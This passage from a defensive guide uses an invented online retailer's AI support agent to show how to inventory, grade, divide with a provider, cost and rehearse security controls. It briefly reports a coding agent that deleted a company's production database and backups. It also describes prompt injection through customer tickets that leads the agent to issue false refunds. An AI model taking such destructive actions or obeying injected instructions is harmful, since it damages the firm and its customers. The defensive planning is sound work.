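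The best evidence that recovery has few working defences therefore comes from experiments rather than blank cells. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested eight unlearning methods and all of them failed, which is direct evidence about a gap already on the 2020 list. The finding covers only part of recovery. A firm can restore credentials, documents and settings by well-known methods, but it can't yet reliably repair a poisoned model without retraining.

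Response is harder to rank. Organisations now have guides, playbooks and at least one detailed public reconstruction of an attack by agents. They have much less evidence about whether responders following those playbooks can contain a real agent in time, because few incidents have been documented in enough detail.

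## How can an organisation find and rank its own gaps?

Recovery may have the fewest working defences across the field, but a particular firm's worst gap can be at any stage. Suppose an online retailer of kitchen appliances has 300 staff and an AI support agent that answers customers' emails using a hosted model. The agent searches a retrieval store of manuals, policies and solved support tickets, looks up customer records, and can issue refunds. The retailer and its figures are invented.

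### Taking the inventory

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises firms to record each agent's owner and purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. It suggests working out the "maximum completed effect", the worst result the agent can produce before it needs another independent decision. The retailer also records who can change each part, because an attacker will look for a part that outsiders can write to.

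| Part | Who can change it | Worst result before another decision |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | the provider | every answer changes overnight |
| Agent software and system prompt | four engineers | the agent loses its refund rules |
| Retrieval store | support staff, and customers through their tickets | one hostile ticket affects many conversations |
| Customer records | staff | the agent discloses any customer's details |
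| Refund tool | two engineers | any number of refunds, each up to the price of the order |
| Agent's credentials | two engineers | a thief reads records and issues refunds without the model |

The inventory already shows two problems. Customers can write to the retrieval store because a nightly job copies solved tickets into it. The $300 limit on refunds exists only in the system prompt, so a misled agent can ignore it.

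### Marking the cells

The retailer needs four of the eight rows in the AI Defense Matrix. It drops the rows for AI-workload platforms, because the provider runs the model, and training data, because the retailer trains no models. It also drops AI-generated code, because the agent writes none, and gateways, because a network rule lets the agent contact only the model, the mail server and the payment system. The retailer should write these reasons down because they may stop applying. For example, if it later fine-tunes a model on its solved tickets, it will need the training-data row again.

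Zeltser and Yu tell practitioners to mark each cell covered, partial or absent, but don't say what evidence each mark requires. The retailer marks a cell covered only if a control protects the whole asset and a test within the past year shows that the control works. It marks the cell partial if the control misses part of the asset or has no such test. The evidence needed for "covered" depends on the stage.

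| Stage | Evidence for "covered" |
|---|---|
| Govern | a signed policy that names one owner |
| Identify | a list that matches the running system |
| Protect | results of attacks on this agent, with the number of attempts |
| Detect | an alert that reached a person after a planted attack |
| Respond | a timed drill |
| Recover | a timed restore, with checks afterwards |

The filled grid gives the main reason for each mark.

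| Asset | Govern | Identify | Protect | Detect | Respond | Recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent software | Covered: policy and owner | Covered: tool list matches | Partial: code review, no attack tests | Partial: logs omit tool arguments | Partial: off switch needs a new release | Covered: prompt rollback worked in June |
| Model | Partial: contract omits security incidents | Covered: exact version on record | Partial: provider's tests only | Absent: no check for changed behaviour | Absent: no security contact at the provider | Partial: older version on offer, no trial |
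| Runtime data | Partial: no rule for tickets | Partial: list omits tickets | Partial: filter checks emails, not stored documents | Absent: no alert for hostile documents | Partial: staff can't trace which sessions read a document | Absent: no backup of the store |
| Agent identities | Covered: owner approves permissions | Covered: key list matches | Partial: refund limit only in the prompt | Absent: no alert for unusual refunds | Partial: revoking a key takes eight hours | Partial: staff can issue new keys, no drill |

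Six cells are covered, 13 are partial and five are absent. Reporting this as "25% covered" would be a mistake. *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (Maiorano, 2026) criticises attack-simulation tools for giving one overall coverage figure, because it hides which kind of defence stops which threat. The retailer's grid can hide this too. The email filter and the missing backup both concern runtime data but matter against different attacks, so the retailer should note the attack beside each mark.

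### Dividing duties with the provider

CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) divides these duties by breaking an AI system into components and giving each one exactly one accountable party. In its worked example, a prompt injection makes a customer chatbot expose personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's susceptibility and for documenting known weaknesses. The platform provider is accountable for keeping customers' systems separate, and the application developer for the guardrails and access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation using the chatbot must classify the data, decide what the chatbot may read and prepare for incidents.

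The retailer built its own agent, so it has the last two roles, and its supplier has the first two. OpenAI divides responsibility similarly, and says that an enterprise remains responsible for the access it grants even if a provider runs the whole agent.

CoSAI breaks its own rule once, when it lists retrieved documents on a managed platform as "shared". The retailer chooses those documents, so it should take that duty. The retailer is also responsible for all six cells for agent software. The table assigns each of the other 18 cells to the retailer (R), the provider (P) or both, in which case each has a separate duty.

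| Stage | Model | Runtime data | Agent identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Govern | R: choose a model. P: document its weaknesses | R: decide what the agent may read. P: state how long it keeps prompts | R: approve permissions |
| Identify | R: record the version. P: give each version a fixed name | R: list the sources | R: list the keys |
| Protect | P: train against attacks, guard the weights | R: limit and screen what the agent reads. P: keep customers' data apart | R: narrow the permissions |
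| Detect | R: repeat fixed test prompts. P: watch for attacks across customers | R: monitor the store. P: pass on filter verdicts | R: monitor the agent's actions |
| Respond | R: stop using the model. P: contain the fault, warn customers | R: isolate documents. P: supply its logs | R: revoke keys. P: reject revoked keys to its own service |
| Recover | R: retest the agent. P: repair the model or offer an older one | R: restore the store | R: issue new keys |

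The retailer can't perform the provider's duties itself, so it needs four promises in the contract. The periods below are suggestions.

- **Notice of incidents.** The provider warns the retailer within 48 hours of an incident affecting the model or the retailer's data, and passes on warnings about attacks on other customers.
- **Access to logs.** The provider keeps its records of the retailer's requests, including filter verdicts, for at least 90 days and supplies them on request.
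- **Fixed model versions.** The retailer can use a named version for a year, with 90 days' notice before the provider withdraws it.
- **Help with investigation.** A named contact answers outside office hours, preserves evidence and tests whether the model itself is at fault.

A mid-sized customer may have to accept the provider's standard terms. Even governments could face this problem. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that senior officials rehearsing an AI crisis depended on what the model's developer chose to share. If the provider refuses a term, the retailer should leave the cell partial and rely on its own logs and daily test prompts.

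A contract also won't make the provider answerable to the retailer's customers. CoSAI cites an airline that had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the bereavement policy. The framework leaves penalties between companies to contracts and the law, so the contract needs to state a remedy for each promise.

### Ranking the gaps

A simple way to rank the gaps is to divide the yearly loss each fix would avoid by its yearly cost:

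$$\text{return} = \frac{L_{\text{before}} - L_{\text{after}}}{C}.$$

Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, applied this formula to simulated losses. They built a question-answering system with a small model and 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers, then attacked it under each control separately. Access control avoided $9.83 of loss per dollar spent, redacting personal details avoided $5.97, and an output filter avoided $0.05. With the filter, all 710 attempts in the three costliest classes of attack still succeeded.

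The ranking depends on simplifying assumptions. Moulton and colleagues assumed that every control cost $30,000. If access control had cost more than about $49,000, redaction would have ranked first. They also modelled access control by making the records unreachable, which leaves out the harder job of giving the right people access. They estimated losses per attack scenario, so a firm still has to estimate how often attacks will occur.

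The retailer makes these estimates:

| Incident | How often | Loss each time | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refunds after an injection | twice a year | $1,000 an hour for 18 hours | $36,000 |
| Stolen agent key | once in ten years | $5,000 an hour for 18 hours | $9,000 |
| Leak of customer records | once in ten years | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Poisoned retrieval store | once in two years | five days out of service at $4,000 a day | $10,000 |

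The 18 hours include ten to notice the attack and eight to revoke the agent's key. Most of the assumed effects in the next table are guesses, but the one for refund limits has some experimental support. *RATION* (2026) reports that explicit limits on single actions and running totals cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 42.3% to 14.7% in simulated telecoms work, and from 53.7% to 9.1% on AgentDyn. The share of ordinary tasks the agents completed fell by three to four percentage points. The retailer uses the smaller of the two reductions in attack success, about 65%.

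| Fix | Assumed effect | Loss avoided a year | Cost a year | Return | Return once refund limits are in place | Return if leaks occur every three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund limits in code | 65% fewer false refunds | $23,400 | $3,000 | 7.8 | – | 7.8 |
| Alert for unusual refunds | notice in 2 hours, not 10 | $20,000 | $5,000 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| Faster revocation | 30 minutes, not 8 hours | $18,750 | $5,000 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 3.8 |
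| Access only to the current customer's record | 80% less loss from leaks | $24,000 | $8,000 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 10.0 |
| Backup and practised rebuild of the store | 1 day out of service, not 5 | $8,000 | $4,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Second filter, for stored documents | stops 20% of injections that now succeed | $15,200 | $12,000 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The retailer should buy refund limits first, then recalculate the ranking after every purchase. The limits, the alert and faster revocation all reduce losses from false refunds, so buying one lowers the value of the other two. Once the limits are in place, access control has the highest return and the second filter costs more than it saves.

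The last column changes only the assumed frequency of leaks, and access control moves from fourth place to first. The retailer can't determine that frequency from its own experience. The chance of seeing no leaks in two years is 82% if they occur at random once in ten years on average, and still 51% if they occur once in three. The ranking is more useful for finding which assumptions matter than for choosing between two fixes with returns of 3.8 and 4.0.

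### Another filter or faster revocation?

These two fixes reduce losses in different ways. If an attack costs $c$ an hour, occurs $n$ times a year, and lasts until the firm has detected it ($t_d$ hours) and revoked the credential ($t_r$ hours), the expected yearly loss is

$$L = n\,c\,(t_d + t_r).$$

A filter lowers $n$, while faster revocation lowers $t_r$. Cutting $t_r$ from 8 hours to 0.5 removes $7.5/18$, or 42%, of the loss from false refunds. To match that, the new filter would have to stop 42% of the injections that now succeed, and it would still do nothing about a stolen key. *No Free Lunch with Guardrails* (2025) lists wrongly blocked content and added delay among the drawbacks of filters.

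On the retailer's initial figures, revocation has the higher return if the retailer notices an attack within about 85 hours. If noticing takes longer, the filter has the higher return because preventing an attack saves more.

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) separates controls that make an attack harder from measures that limit the loss afterwards, such as alerts and key rotation. A budget should cover both, but a ranking based only on attack success rates would leave out the benefit of revocation, which limits the loss after an attack succeeds.

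Some harm happens too quickly for a team to stop it by revoking a key. Lumenova AI (2026), a vendor, relays a founder's account of a coding agent that deleted his company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The best protection would have been to deny the agent permission to delete the data. Likewise, the retailer should restrict access to customer records before relying on a filter or revocation to prevent leaks.

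### Rehearsing a whole incident

Even a well-marked grid doesn't show whether the stages work together. To test this, the retailer can plant an instruction in a support ticket and let a copy of the agent retrieve it. The instruction asks for a one-dollar refund to a test account. The copy uses invented customer records but sends its alerts to the real on-call staff. If the copy doesn't issue the refund, the tester should trigger it by hand, since the test is meant to time how quickly the staff and their tools respond.

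SANS, which trains security staff, suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within an hour if an attack began at 2 a.m. on a Saturday. The retailer buys the alert, faster revocation and backups, and then starts its rehearsal at that time.

| Stage | Clock starts | Clock stops | Assumed | First rehearsal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | the agent reads the document | a person declares an incident | 2 hours | 55 hours |
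| Contain | a person declares an incident | old credentials fail and no session can read the document | 30 minutes | 95 minutes |
| Recover | containment is complete | the restored agent passes its checks | 1 day | 3 days |

The alert fired within 20 minutes, but its severity was too low to page anyone, so staff saw it on Monday morning. SANS describes the same failure in a real attack by an autonomous agent in July 2026. The retailer shouldn't use 55 hours in the ranking as its average time to notice an attack, because staff would notice a weekday attack sooner.

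Containment took longer than planned because a token issued before the shutdown remained valid for another hour. OpenAI warns that stopping an agent and revoking its authority are separate operations, and neither guarantees the other. The organisation should therefore keep timing containment until a request using the old token fails.

Recovery took three days because the nightly job copied the hostile ticket back into the clean store. Staff noticed only when they repeated the original query. They then removed the ticket at its source, rebuilt the store, and tested both the attack and ordinary requests. Measured recovery time should therefore run until the restore has been checked.

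The retailer should also message the provider's security contact during the rehearsal and time the reply. CoSAI calls for testing the off switch of highly autonomous agents monthly or after each deployment. An agent that issues refunds on its own probably counts as highly autonomous. A full rehearsal takes more work, so once or twice a year is more realistic.

### What published exercises have found

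Published exercises have mostly been discussions. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* describes two. In the first, participants worked through a simulated attack involving an AI system and looked for better ways to share information. It lasted four hours, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*. The second tested a draft of CISA's collaboration playbook.

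Shamir and colleagues describe exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played ministers during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model. The officials had no agreed thresholds for a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. The retailer could make the same mistake on a smaller scale, so it should decide in advance what counts as an incident. It could, for example, count any refund to an account that doesn't match the order.

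None of these accounts gives times for detection, containment and recovery. So the retailer has no published benchmark for its 55 hours and can only check whether its next rehearsal goes faster.

### Where a small team should start

A team of two or three people can't fill every cell. For an agent like the retailer's, a sensible order would be:

1. List what the agent can read and do, and name one owner.
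2. Put refund limits in code, and require a person to approve anything larger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends human approval for financial actions.
3. Check access rights before the agent retrieves a record. Screening its answer afterwards is too late to keep the record from the model.
4. Build an off switch and practise revoking the agent's credentials.
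5. Send the logs to protected central storage, and keep a clean copy of the retrieval store.
6. Spend an hour talking through an injected document.

The off switch needs a written plan for running the business without the agent. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) says every AI system needs a short-term containment plan before deployment, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% involved no attacker. That sample predates today's agents, but it's another reason to start with limits and an off switch, because they also help when the agent makes a mistake.

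The Isle of Man's cyber security centre (CSC) suggests leaked data and a compromised connector as scenarios for later exercises. A small team can investigate an incident without owning graphics processors. SANS advises renting access to a suitable model and approving the arrangement beforehand.

The retailer can leave several expensive defences to its provider, including protecting the weights from theft, screening the original training data, scanning the model for backdoors and detecting attempts to copy it. The provider also has to retrain the model if someone has poisoned it. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) covers 18 control areas for these providers.

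The retailer would take on some of these duties if it fine-tuned a model on its own tickets. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* recommends starting with a data audit, privacy tests, version control, and tests to check that fine-tuning hasn't weakened the model's safety training.
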